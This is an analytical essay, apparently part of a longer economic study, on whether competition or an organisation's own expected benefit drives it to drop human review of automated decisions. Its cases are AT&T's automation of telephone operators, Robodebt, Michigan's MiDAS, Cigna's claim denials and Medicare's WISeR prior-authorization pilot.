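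Competition didn't push most independents into automating either. They had roughly four million telephones in 1915, so 400,000 automatic lines were about a tenth of their service, or somewhat more if several households shared a line. Company size by itself also doesn't explain much. Purple Motes found that in 1939, among companies with more than 1,000 telephones and some automatic switching, larger companies had not automated a significantly larger share of their lines.

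Independents also competed with Bell by advertising privacy, lower costs and freedom from operators' mistakes, while Bell advertised its operators' superior service. Rivalry may therefore have given Bell a reason to keep its operators, which would make G negative.

*Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* argues the opposite, that competition from Automatic Electric, the maker of Strowger's equipment, forced Bell to catch up. Farley may be right that Bell would have moved more slowly without it. AT&T's engineers inspected independents' automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and other cities in 1904, and the company gained further experience from automatic exchanges it acquired. This shows that AT&T learned from the independents, but it could have done so without fearing them. By the time AT&T converted its own exchanges in large numbers, most of its service areas had no competing company.

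### What AT&T's choice reveals about its own benefit

AT&T replaced operators in cities where few customers could have switched to a rival, so automation there was probably worthwhile for its own sake. The value of b therefore appears to have been positive for large cities from about 1919 and negative for small towns until much later. However, AT&T still faced some competition in the early dial years.

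The sources disagree about what made b positive. Price thinks wage inflation during and after the First World War was probably the most important factor. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs were no more likely to convert, although the share of young women working for telephone companies was rising rapidly before cutovers. In their 2022 draft, they also found that cities with an operators' union were about 10 percentage points more likely to convert by 1940, but the later version omits this result. Higher wages and strikes would both raise b, because they make operators more expensive regardless of what other telephone companies do.

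Rate-of-return regulation complicates the inference because it could let a company gain from machines that cost more than the operators they replaced. Under this system, regulators set prices that let a company recover its costs and earn a permitted return on its capital. If a company may earn 7% on capital that costs it 5% to raise, spending $1 million on switching equipment adds $20,000 a year to its profit. Spending $1 million on operators' wages adds nothing, because the company only recovers what it paid.

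The same regulation can also discourage automation, because a company that must pass its savings on to customers has less reason to look for them, but Feigenbaum and Gross judge that in practice it encouraged capital spending. Newspapers reported that telephone companies often raised their rates when dial service arrived, sometimes explicitly to cover the installation. AT&T could also exploit the fact that states regulated local prices while the federal government regulated interstate ones. Because local and interstate service used the same equipment, the company could assign more of its cost to the stricter states and ask them for higher rates.

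AT&T kept operators in small towns for decades, which suggests that real costs mattered. If it had mainly wanted to inflate its capital, it would have had reason to install machines everywhere. But regulators might have refused to pay for plainly wasteful equipment, so the pattern doesn't show how much regulation contributed to automation. AT&T's b was probably positive under the rules it faced, but an unregulated company with the same equipment and wages might have found automation less attractive.

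A monopoly can also ignore customers who prefer dealing with a person. In 1930, after dial telephones unexpectedly appeared in senators' offices, the US Senate passed a resolution demanding manual ones. The banker J. P. Morgan refused to dial, and the New York Telephone Company laid a special line to his office so he could keep using an operator. An ordinary subscriber who felt the same way had to dial or do without a telephone. A company with competitors might have lost that subscriber, so its b + G could have been negative even where AT&T's b was positive.

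It is equally hard to tell whether AT&T automated slowly because it had little competition. The technical and organisational obstacles would have delayed a competitive firm too, and the Depression and wartime limits on copper also interrupted the work. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that more competition would have slowed AT&T down, because each company would have had fewer customers over which to spread the cost. They cite research on American cement plants, which were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns when they faced more competition.

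Other telephone monopolies took just as long to automate. State-owned organisations in Britain and Australia opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, and Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. This makes it unlikely that AT&T's ownership or its particular form of regulation explains the delay, but we can't infer from other monopolies how quickly a competitive system would have automated.

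### Operators did not review a machine's decisions

The analogy with human review is limited, because operators connected calls themselves rather than approving connections a machine had proposed. The closest they came to review was checking the caller's request, for example by noticing that a number made no sense before connecting it. Dialling removed that check, and operators then became involved only after something had gone wrong.

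It can also be cheaper to remove someone who checks a task than to replace someone who does it. AT&T had to buy equipment, rewire exchanges and retrain millions of customers before it could do without its operators. A lender whose software already scores every application can stop reviewing the scores by changing a setting, so a monopoly might drop human review far faster than AT&T dropped its operators. But a wrong number usually wastes a minute of the caller's time, while a wrongly refused loan can lead to a lawsuit, so even a monopoly has a reason to keep the reviewer.

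People who review AI decisions may also do other work that a business needs, as telephone operators did. A loan officer who checks automated decisions may also explain refusals to customers, notice fraud and train new staff. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by only about a third after a cutover to mechanical switching, because companies still needed them for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies. The operators who remained were older on average, and Feigenbaum and Gross infer that the calls left to them were more complex.

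## Public agencies that automated without rivals in Australia and Michigan

Public agencies in Australia and Michigan went further than AT&T and let software decide, without a person checking, whether someone owed the government money or had committed fraud. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 until late 2019. Michigan's system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings on its own between 2013 and 2015. Neither agency could lose claimants to a competitor, because people who need unemployment benefits have nowhere else to apply. These cases are therefore evidence about delegation itself, since the choice of an actor sheltered from competition should show the sign of b.

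### How Robodebt removed the officers' checks

In Australia, the income support a person receives depends on how much they earn each fortnight. The Department of Human Services paid these benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. Officials had long compared the earnings recipients declared with other government records. The tax office's figures gave only total earnings for the year or for a period the employer had named. A mismatch with them did not prove an overpayment, so an officer investigated before demanding repayment.

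The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how this changed. The overview of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the old and new procedures.

| Step | Before 2015 | Under the online system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, those most likely to involve an overpayment | 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, with more years added later |
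| First enquiry | An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient | A letter told the recipient to explain the mismatch online |
| Evidence of earnings | The officer could require employers to give details of pay | The recipient had to find the evidence, sometimes for work five years earlier |
| Averaging the total over the period | Rare, and often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless the recipient supplied other figures that the department accepted |

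The department wanted as little contact with recipients as possible. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told officers to direct people to the website.

Averaging gave wrong answers whenever earnings were uneven. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the next 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. The tax office's records show $13,000 for the year, and the software divides this by 26 to get $500 a fortnight. It then records 13 × $500, or $6,500, as undeclared income for the months in which she earned nothing.

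A simplified benefit might pay $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The software would then calculate that she had been overpaid by (500 − 100) × 0.5 = $200 every fortnight, or $2,600 in total, and the department could add a 10% penalty, though she owed nothing. The average also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but she drew no benefits then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

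The error could also favour the recipient. If the same woman had drawn full benefits all year and declared no earnings, averaging would have produced a debt of $5,200 (26 × $200) instead of the correct $5,850 (13 × $450).

Human Services dropped the check before the software was ready. From July 2015, staff ran a manual version of the programme, but if a recipient did not respond, they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2016 that the process could not find all the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. Human Services had kept staff in the process but removed much of their reviewing role. The online system opened fully in September 2016 and sent 20,000 notices a week.

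### Where the idea came from

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation into six people involved in the scheme, traces the idea to the compliance branch of Human Services in early 2014. Staff there were looking for ways to simplify their work. One director asked why they needed to verify data from a trusted source at all, and suggested the tax office as a model.

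Tax data for 2013–14 produced 260,000 mismatches, but the branch had the staff to review only about 30,000 a year. At that rate, the 866,857 mismatches from the three previous years would have taken almost 29 years to clear.

Without automation, then, officials would have left most of these files alone rather than check them by hand. An early plan kept the traditional method for the highest-risk cases. The financial appeal lay mainly in collecting debts that the department could not otherwise afford to pursue, more than in saving the wages of its existing officers. The proposal to ministers put gross savings from these reviews at $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per mismatch. This was most of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

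Officials had warnings before anyone approved the scheme. In November 2014, policy staff at Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the law and that nobody could defend decisions based on it in a court or tribunal. In December, the department's lawyers wrote that the resulting debts might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services had also tested the method. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, notes that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated manually. Some of those differences may have been small, but another internal analysis found that averaging increased debts by 13%.

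Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, authorised further work in February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved the measure in March. The proposal before the committee did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he failed to ask why legislation was no longer considered necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this finding, reasoning that ministers had to rely on their departments and that the measure was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission.

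It did find that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services about averaging in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and judged the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal case. If Cabinet did not know what it was approving, its approval shows that ministers wanted the savings, while the officials who designed the scheme preferred to remove review.

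About 60% of the recipients in the 2015 pilots did not respond, so officials could have expected the system to use averaging in most cases. By late January 2017, the system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to it. After newspapers reported wrong debts and a suicide, the government required a manual step before the system could use averaging. The manual step did not make averaging accurate or lawful, and the scheme continued in modified form for more than two years.

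In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the Federal Court declared the same. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

### MiDAS and its fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. According to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), its goals included better customer service and more accurate data. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in a lawsuit brought by claimants, the software also searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected money from their wages and tax refunds.

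Another opinion in that lawsuit, also from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes an averaging error like Australia's, though the court may have been repeating the plaintiffs' account. MiDAS spread a worker's income for a quarter evenly over every week, even if she had truthfully reported no income in some of them. A woman who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks, including the eight when she had no work.

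The system would then send her a questionnaire to answer within ten days. If she did not return it, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software found that she had committed fraud, according to the summary on Justia of a later appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). This went further than Robodebt, which issued debt claims but did not formally find people dishonest. Government Technology describes Michigan's quadruple penalties as the highest in the country. A quadruple penalty on $2,400 of benefits is $9,600.

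Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 ran from start to finish without human review. Few organisations have admitted so directly to delegating decisions.

The Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% in a review of cases that the computer had decided. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure of 92% for appeals, citing the state auditor's finding that only 8% of them ended with the fraud finding intact. People who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so the rate for appeals could exaggerate how often the system was wrong.

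A third figure is much lower. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a press release from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, reports that the agency was re-examining about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had so far reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year. These appear to be the cases that the first review left out, in which MiDAS was involved but did not act alone. If so, staff may have prevented many false accusations. However, the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways, and staff still let through so many wrong findings that they cannot have been checking very carefully.

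In autumn 2015, the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to the television station FOX 17 (2016). The wider review led to $20.8 million in refunds, the business group SBAM reported. In the federal lawsuit, an appeals panel sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, according to Ferguson (2023), in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement, which a state court approved in January 2024. There were about 3,000 plaintiffs, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, so the average is roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

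### Pressures that could take the place of a rival

These agencies could not lose claimants to another agency, but they may have faced another kind of rivalry, most obviously over budgets. If a finance ministry cuts the funding of any department that fails to save $100 million, the threat doesn't depend on what other departments do, so it belongs in b. If the ministry instead cuts the funding of whichever department offers the smallest saving, a department that keeps its reviewers is worse off when others dismiss theirs, so it faces a loss, L, much as a firm does.

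The Australian evidence fits a general demand for savings better than it fits competition between departments. The Attorney-General's Department's summary describes a powerful drive for savings and growing pressure on the compliance branch to handle more cases. In November 2014, Withnell suggested that Human Services might use the expected savings as an offset to help pay for its other proposals. A department would value those savings even if it had no competitors.

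There was some rivalry between Human Services and Social Services. When a colleague sent the analysis of tax mismatches to Social Services, Withnell complained that "now we have given away control of it!" Social Services also wanted a new compliance measure for the next budget, but its staff advised against this one, so Human Services was in no danger of Social Services introducing it first. Rivalry over control explains the secrecy better than the decision to stop checking.

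The timing also suggests that the idea did not begin with a minister's order. The compliance branch wrote its first papers between January and March 2014, and Morrison asked for proposals only in late December. However, the government elected in September 2013 had listed budget control as its second priority, so staff already knew what kind of proposal it would welcome.

Michigan Public (2016) reported that a state fund containing unemployment penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. This revenue gave Michigan a reason to keep the system, but it doesn't show that officials expected the money when they began developing the software in 2011.

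Governments do face rivals in elections. A party that fears looking softer on welfare than its opponents may find it politically risky to keep a slow and careful process. The Royal Commission described anti-welfare rhetoric as easy populism and found it on both sides of Australian politics. In 2016 the governing Coalition included further welfare compliance measures in its election commitments, and the savings were a significant part of its plan to balance the budget.

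But this came after officials had designed and started the scheme. Voters could hardly have demanded the removal of officers' checks in 2015 either, since the government presented the package as fraud prevention and debt recovery, and even the Cabinet proposal omitted averaging. Electoral rivalry probably increased the demand for savings and helped the scheme expand. Once the public knew how the scheme worked, elections also created pressure against it. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls the inquiry a key election commitment of the government that replaced the Coalition.

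Contractors are a more plausible influence in Michigan than in Australia. Two companies, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, played key roles in developing and implementing MiDAS, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A company that sells such software has an interest in exaggerating what it will save, and an agency that believes the claim will overestimate b. But the companies' work on MiDAS doesn't show that they pressed a reluctant agency to buy it, and according to the appeal summary in Justia, the agency itself wanted to automate as many parts of the process as possible. In Australia, the idea came from inside the department, and the consultancy PwC became involved only in 2017, to help with operational problems.

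The last possible source of pressure is comparison with other public bodies. The tax office could not take away clients from the Human Services director who mentioned it. He may have been learning from it, or he may have thought a respected example would make the proposal easier to sell. If he was learning from it, its approach did not suit his department well, because a yearly total can be enough to work out a year's income tax but cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

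None of these pressures resembles a rival forcing an unwilling agency to drop review. The officials behind Robodebt seem to have expected a benefit that did not depend on what anyone else did, so their b was positive in their view. The evidence on Michigan's motives is more limited, but it suggests the same.

### Errors that count as savings

Because b counts harm to other people only when it comes back to the agency, a mistake in debt collection can even look like a gain. Suppose that a check costs $100 and would have stopped a false demand for $600. An agency that skips the check saves $100 and collects $600 that it is not owed. If one person in five gets the money back, and each successful complaint costs the agency $200 to handle, the average gain is

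100 + 0.8 × 600 − 0.2 × 200 = $540

If everyone gets the money back, the result is 100 − 200 = −$100. The agency's gain becomes a loss even though the software is as inaccurate as before. Society gains nothing when $600 moves from a claimant to the state by mistake, and it bears the claimant's lost time and distress, which do not appear in the agency's accounts.

Both agencies made it hard for people to challenge decisions successfully. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. When a tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, Human Services corrected that person's case and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so few other recipients could learn of them. In Michigan, the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused in 2014, which prevented them from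 appealing in time. Many appealed anyway, so some of the work the agency had saved its own staff fell to judges. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge reached more than 26,000 in April 2015.

In Australia, the costs eventually fell on the government too. Human Services had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and the government never made the promised savings. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at $971 million, in addition to refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. Robodebt's true b was therefore probably negative, even for the government. An actor's choice shows only the benefit it expected, and these officials had been told in 2014 that the method was unreliable.

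The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a body to audit automated systems and a legal framework with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published rules, but it did not recommend that a person check every automated decision. The proposed measures would make errors easier to discover and reverse, which would lower an agency's b and make human review more attractive to it.

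The same reasoning limits what firms can learn from the two cases. A lender that wrongly approves a loan loses its own money, and a shop that overcharges its customers may lose them to another shop. A benefits agency that overcharges claimants has neither problem, so it may want to remove review where a firm with equally inaccurate software would keep it.

### The agencies that cause no scandal

Robodebt and MiDAS are well documented because they failed so badly. An agency that keeps its caseworkers gives nobody a reason to sue over automation, and one that automates successfully may attract little attention. The two cases therefore show that agencies without rivals sometimes remove human review, but not how often they do, or whether they do so more or less than competing firms.

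Australia's welfare agencies matched income data and used averaging long before Robodebt, but officers investigated first and generally treated averaging as a last resort. The agencies had no competitors then either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this earlier process apparently led to few overestimates and few, if any, complaints.

So being sheltered from competition did not by itself lead to delegation. By 2014, officials could obtain tax data in bulk and collect explanations online, and the government badly wanted savings. The bulk data and online collection made it cheaper to act without an officer, and the pressure to save made the expected revenue more valuable to the department. All three changes raised the department's b without any change in rivalry. But the earlier officers may not have worked under the same pressure to save, so the comparison doesn't show that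 an agency could have resisted it.

A better test would be to study an agency that bought a similar system under similar pressure and still let its caseworkers decide. Austria's public employment service is one candidate because it planned for an algorithm to score jobseekers' prospects while caseworkers kept the final say. To establish that caseworkers made the decisions in practice as well as on paper, one would need to know how often they overruled the score, how much time they had for each case, and whether their managers discouraged them from disagreeing with it.

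Both agencies that caused scandals also restored human review. Michigan required staff to verify fraud findings, and Australia added a manual step in 2017, although no competing agency had done so first. Public criticism and the threat of litigation had made unreviewed decisions riskier. Australia's decision was less sincere than Michigan's. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Australian minister wanted partly to improve the system and partly to repair its public image, and he would not consider giving up averaging. An agency that mainly wants to look careful can do so by adding a reviewer who applies the same faulty rule.

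To estimate how often agencies without rivals delegate decisions to automated systems, researchers would have to choose a group of agencies before knowing how their systems turned out. They would then record which decisions each agency automated, who could still stop a decision, and what savings managers had promised. Researchers could also compare a public insurer such as American Medicare with private insurers, which review similar claims but compete with one another.

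## Claim review by competing insurers and by public Medicare in the United States

American health insurers and the public Medicare programme both decide whether to pay for treatments, but insurers face more pressure from rivals. Medicare covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Beneficiaries can choose traditional Medicare, which the government runs, or a Medicare Advantage plan from a private insurer, which receives a fixed sum for each member. If rivalry makes payers remove human review, doctors should have less say over denials at private insurers than in traditional Medicare.

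Records from the insurer Cigna are direct evidence of delegation to software, because they show how long doctors spent on each denial. The evidence on other insurers and on Medicare is mostly about whether they adopted software and what happened to denials or treatments afterwards.

### How Cigna denied claims in bulk

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna used a system called PxDx to mark claims for denial, and that, according to former employees, doctors then signed off on these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. The software marks a claim if the patient's diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list of conditions for which it considers the test or treatment acceptable.

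In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that a denial after treatment doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, found this explanation hard to believe because Cigna used to pay these claims. He now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, so he has an interest too, but a 2014 company presentation supports him. It discussed a nerve test that Cigna was paying for without any review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let Cigna deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million,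 or $135 per claim. They acknowledged that customers would dislike the change, and Cigna added the test.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, explained that it saved money because an ordinary denial involved a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars, which made it cheaper to pay small claims. Suppose a test costs $250 and a proper review costs $300. An insurer that reviews and denies the claim spends $50 more than if it had paid. If a doctor's signature costs almost nothing, the denial saves about $250. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. Even if all of them won, after a review costing $300 each, the average saving would fall by only 0.05 × (250 + 300) = $27.50.

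Even an insurer with no rivals could decide against reviewing every rejection by hand. Muney said such reviews would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. In ProPublica's account, neither he nor any other former employee mentions a threat from a rival. Competition may still have influenced Cigna, since employers compare prices when they choose an insurer. Muney had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, so Cigna may have been copying a method that worked, trying to match a competitor's costs, or both.

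As with Robodebt, the software also handled cases that staff had not been checking. Cigna had been paying claims for the nerve test without review, and with the software it began denying some of them, still without review.

### Denial rates at three Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before treating a patient. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS handled requests for care after a hospital stay. The table shows the share of those requests each company denied. The combined figures for Humana and CVS are averages of their rates for the three types of facility, weighted by the number of requests.

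| Insurer | Skilled nursing facilities, 2019 and 2022 | Rehabilitation facilities, 2019 and 2022 | Long-term acute care hospitals, 2019 and 2022 | All three combined, 2019 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4%, 12.6% | 43.6%, 71.4% | 53.7%, 83.7% | 8.7%, 22.7% |
| Humana | 7.1%, 6.3% | 55.4%, 51.3% | 57.3%, 61.4% | 21%, 25% |
| CVS | 18.8%, 19.7% | 39.3%, 48.1% | 61.7%, 72.5% | 24%, 26% |

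The largest change came at UnitedHealthcare, which in 2021 began moving this care to naviHealth, a sister company whose algorithm predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a facility. In one 2019 case, the algorithm appears to have predicted 16.6 days, and naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. But UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had already risen from 1.4% to 4.1% in 2020, before naviHealth took over, so the algorithm can't have caused the whole increase.

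UnitedHealthcare also tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those to set aside for staff. According to internal minutes, handling was faster during the test, and denials rose because staff found evidence against a treatment that the original review had missed. A committee tentatively approved the model. The Senate subcommittee notes that clinicians still issued the denials.

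All three companies said their automated systems could only approve requests and that people made every final denial. UnitedHealthcare added that naviHealth's algorithm did not decide admissions and a company slide suggesting otherwise was wrong. CVS's reviewers could see what the software recommended, but CVS said it did not direct them to look. The subcommittee cites press reports that UnitedHealthcare gave its reviewers targets for following the algorithm's predictions, which would make their review largely a formality. The subcommittee's own documents don't show how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

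Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after training sessions that stressed how expensive these hospitals were. The subcommittee found no evidence that software had caused the rise, and some of it was a return to normal after the pandemic. An insurer can evidently deny more care while keeping its human reviewers, so a rising denial rate is weak evidence that it has delegated review to software.

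### What CVS expected to gain, and where rivals came in

CVS came close to calculating b, its own net benefit from removing review. In 2019 it tested a model that would approve hospital and nursing admissions automatically. Each automatic approval saves a reviewer's time, but CVS loses money if the reviewer would have denied the request. CVS tried two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. The more cautious setting wrongly approved 1.5% of cases, by CVS's standards, and saved about $3.6 million net. The other wrongly approved 2.1% and lost more than $400,000.

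The errors were concentrated in care after a hospital stay, where the cautious setting wrongly approved 5.2% of admissions, compared with 0.5% for acute hospitals. CVS staff suggested automatic approval for 2.0% of these admissions, compared with 12.2% for its Medicare Advantage division overall. So b was positive for some admissions and negative for others, and the calculation did not include competitors' actions. CVS said it used these models only for analysis during the years the subcommittee studied.

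CVS saved far more from denials than it expected to save on reviewers' time. In a later presentation, from 2022, it estimated that approving up to 174,000 initial reviews automatically would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of the same type of request had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each. Reviewers had issued those denials, so the $2.5 billion is not a benefit of removing review. But it gives an insurer, even one with no rivals, a strong reason to want software that helps reviewers find grounds for denial.

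The documents do contain some evidence of competitive pressure. In April 2021, CVS managers had to find $19.5 million of savings for the following year, and one wrote that their colleagues needed the ideas "fast for their bid". The subcommittee thinks this meant insurers' annual bids to offer Medicare Advantage plans. The managers' largest proposed saving came from AI that monitored patients in nursing facilities. An insurer with lower costs can offer cheaper or more generous plans, so a rival's savings could hurt CVS. But any insurer paid a fixed sum per member gains from spending less on care, with or without rivals, and the email doesn't show whether CVS would have preferred all insurers to hold back from using AI this way.

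At Humana, competition may have favoured more careful decisions. According to a training slide, the company's star rating, which people use to choose a plan, depended partly on how often an outside reviewer overturned its denials. G could therefore be negative for decisions that affect the rating. This pressure is probably weak because patients challenged fewer than 10% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2022. Humana could also protect its rating by writing denials that would be upheld on appeal.

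UnitedHealthcare's combined denial rate was less than half its competitors' in 2019 and close to theirs by 2022. It might have been catching up, although insurers don't publish denial rates for these types of care, and UnitedHealthcare came to deny rehabilitation at a much higher rate than either competitor. A shared contractor, naviHealth, is another possible link. It had worked for Humana since 2017 and could have carried methods from one insurer to another without any competitive pressure between them.

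### Traditional Medicare begins to use AI

Before 2026, traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment. Its regional contractors reviewed requests for some services, according to what appears to be a government legal opinion in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, expanded prior authorization through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. When it announced the model, CMS (2025) said it wanted to protect patients and taxpayers from unnecessary services, fraud and waste.

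According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, WISeR runs from January 2026 to the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services such as skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulation and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and excludes emergency care. Doctors can request approval before treatment. If they don't, a contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

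CMS hired six private technology companies, one for each state. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the companies earn a share of the savings from requests and claims they refuse. For prior authorization, CMS starts from average spending on the service in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. If that average is $1,000 and these steps leave the company with 10%, it earns $100 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The company receives only one payment per patient for each service, bears the cost of repeated requests, and loses the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments for inaccurate ones.

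Software may approve a prior authorization request by itself, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. When a doctor skips prior authorization, a clinician must review the claim whether or not the contractor refuses it.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after WISeR began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to other states, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% between January and June. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that don't yet require authorization, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing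 care was wasteful or necessary. The fall also includes any care that doctors stopped seeking because of the paperwork, so it doesn't measure how often contractors refused care.

Patients and doctors told KFF Health News about errors and long waits in the programme's early months, and contractors were still adding features in the spring, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). TechTarget reported that CMS asked at least four of the six contractors for explanations or plans to correct problems, citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme, puts the first-time approval rate in Texas at 62%, citing federal and company officials.

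### Does the comparison isolate rivalry?

Traditional Medicare's adoption of AI shows that a payer can automate part of its claim review without pressure from rivals. Medicare does compete for members with private Medicare Advantage plans, but that competition should have discouraged WISeR, because adding prior authorization makes CMS's own programme less attractive to people who chose it to avoid denials. Mary Langley, a retired woman in Oklahoma, told HPPR (*As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews*, 2026) that she had paid more for traditional Medicare because she didn't want private insurers denying her claims. Losing members like her could also cost the government money. The Senate subcommittee cites an estimate that the government spent 22% more on Medicare Advantage members in 2024 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare.

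CMS had reasons to act that didn't involve a rival. Skin substitutes alone accounted for $10.3 billion of Medicare spending in 2024, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. CMS may also have learned from insurers, since it required contractors to have experience with such technology, including work for other payers.

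But WISeR added checks to treatments that Medicare had mostly paid for automatically, and CMS required a clinician for denials. So unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, it isn't a clear case of a public body removing human review. Private insurers have much the same rule on paper. Cigna's doctors signed every PxDx denial, and the three Medicare Advantage insurers said that people made all of their denials. The formal rules therefore show no effect of rivalry, and any difference between Medicare and private insurers must lie in how carefully the clinicians work.

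Each WISeR contractor has a financial reason to hurry its clinicians. If a clinician costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25, a quarter of the $100 fee in the example above, while a 1.2-second review costs 5 cents. Audits and lost payments discourage rushing. Each contractor is the only one in its state, so if its clinicians do rush, the payment formula is a more likely cause than a competitor, although the companies may also be competing for future contracts. Figures on how long the clinicians spend on each refusal, and how often they overrule the software, would allow a direct comparison with Cigna.

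If they turn out to be more careful than Cigna's doctors, politics could be the reason. Medicare's members can complain to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office found in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it (Fu, 2026, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). A member of Congress has sponsored a bill to roll back the programme. This political pressure gives CMS good reason, with or without competitors, to promise that no machine will refuse care by itself.

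The law may also explain why every payer involves people in denials but automates approvals. An insurer that cared only about money would often prefer the opposite, because a wrong approval costs it the price of treatment, while a wrong denial costs it little unless the patient appeals. Muney's complaint about hiring more doctors suggests that Cigna would have had few doctors sign PxDx denials if the rules had not required a doctor's signature.

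### Insurers and laws that require a clinician's decision

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows insurers to use AI in reviewing claims but requires a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to make any decision to deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. The law covers state-regulated insurers, so it resembles the binding rule in the joint-outcome question. An insurer should welcome such a rule if rivals are forcing it to remove human review, and resist it if it prefers to remove that review.

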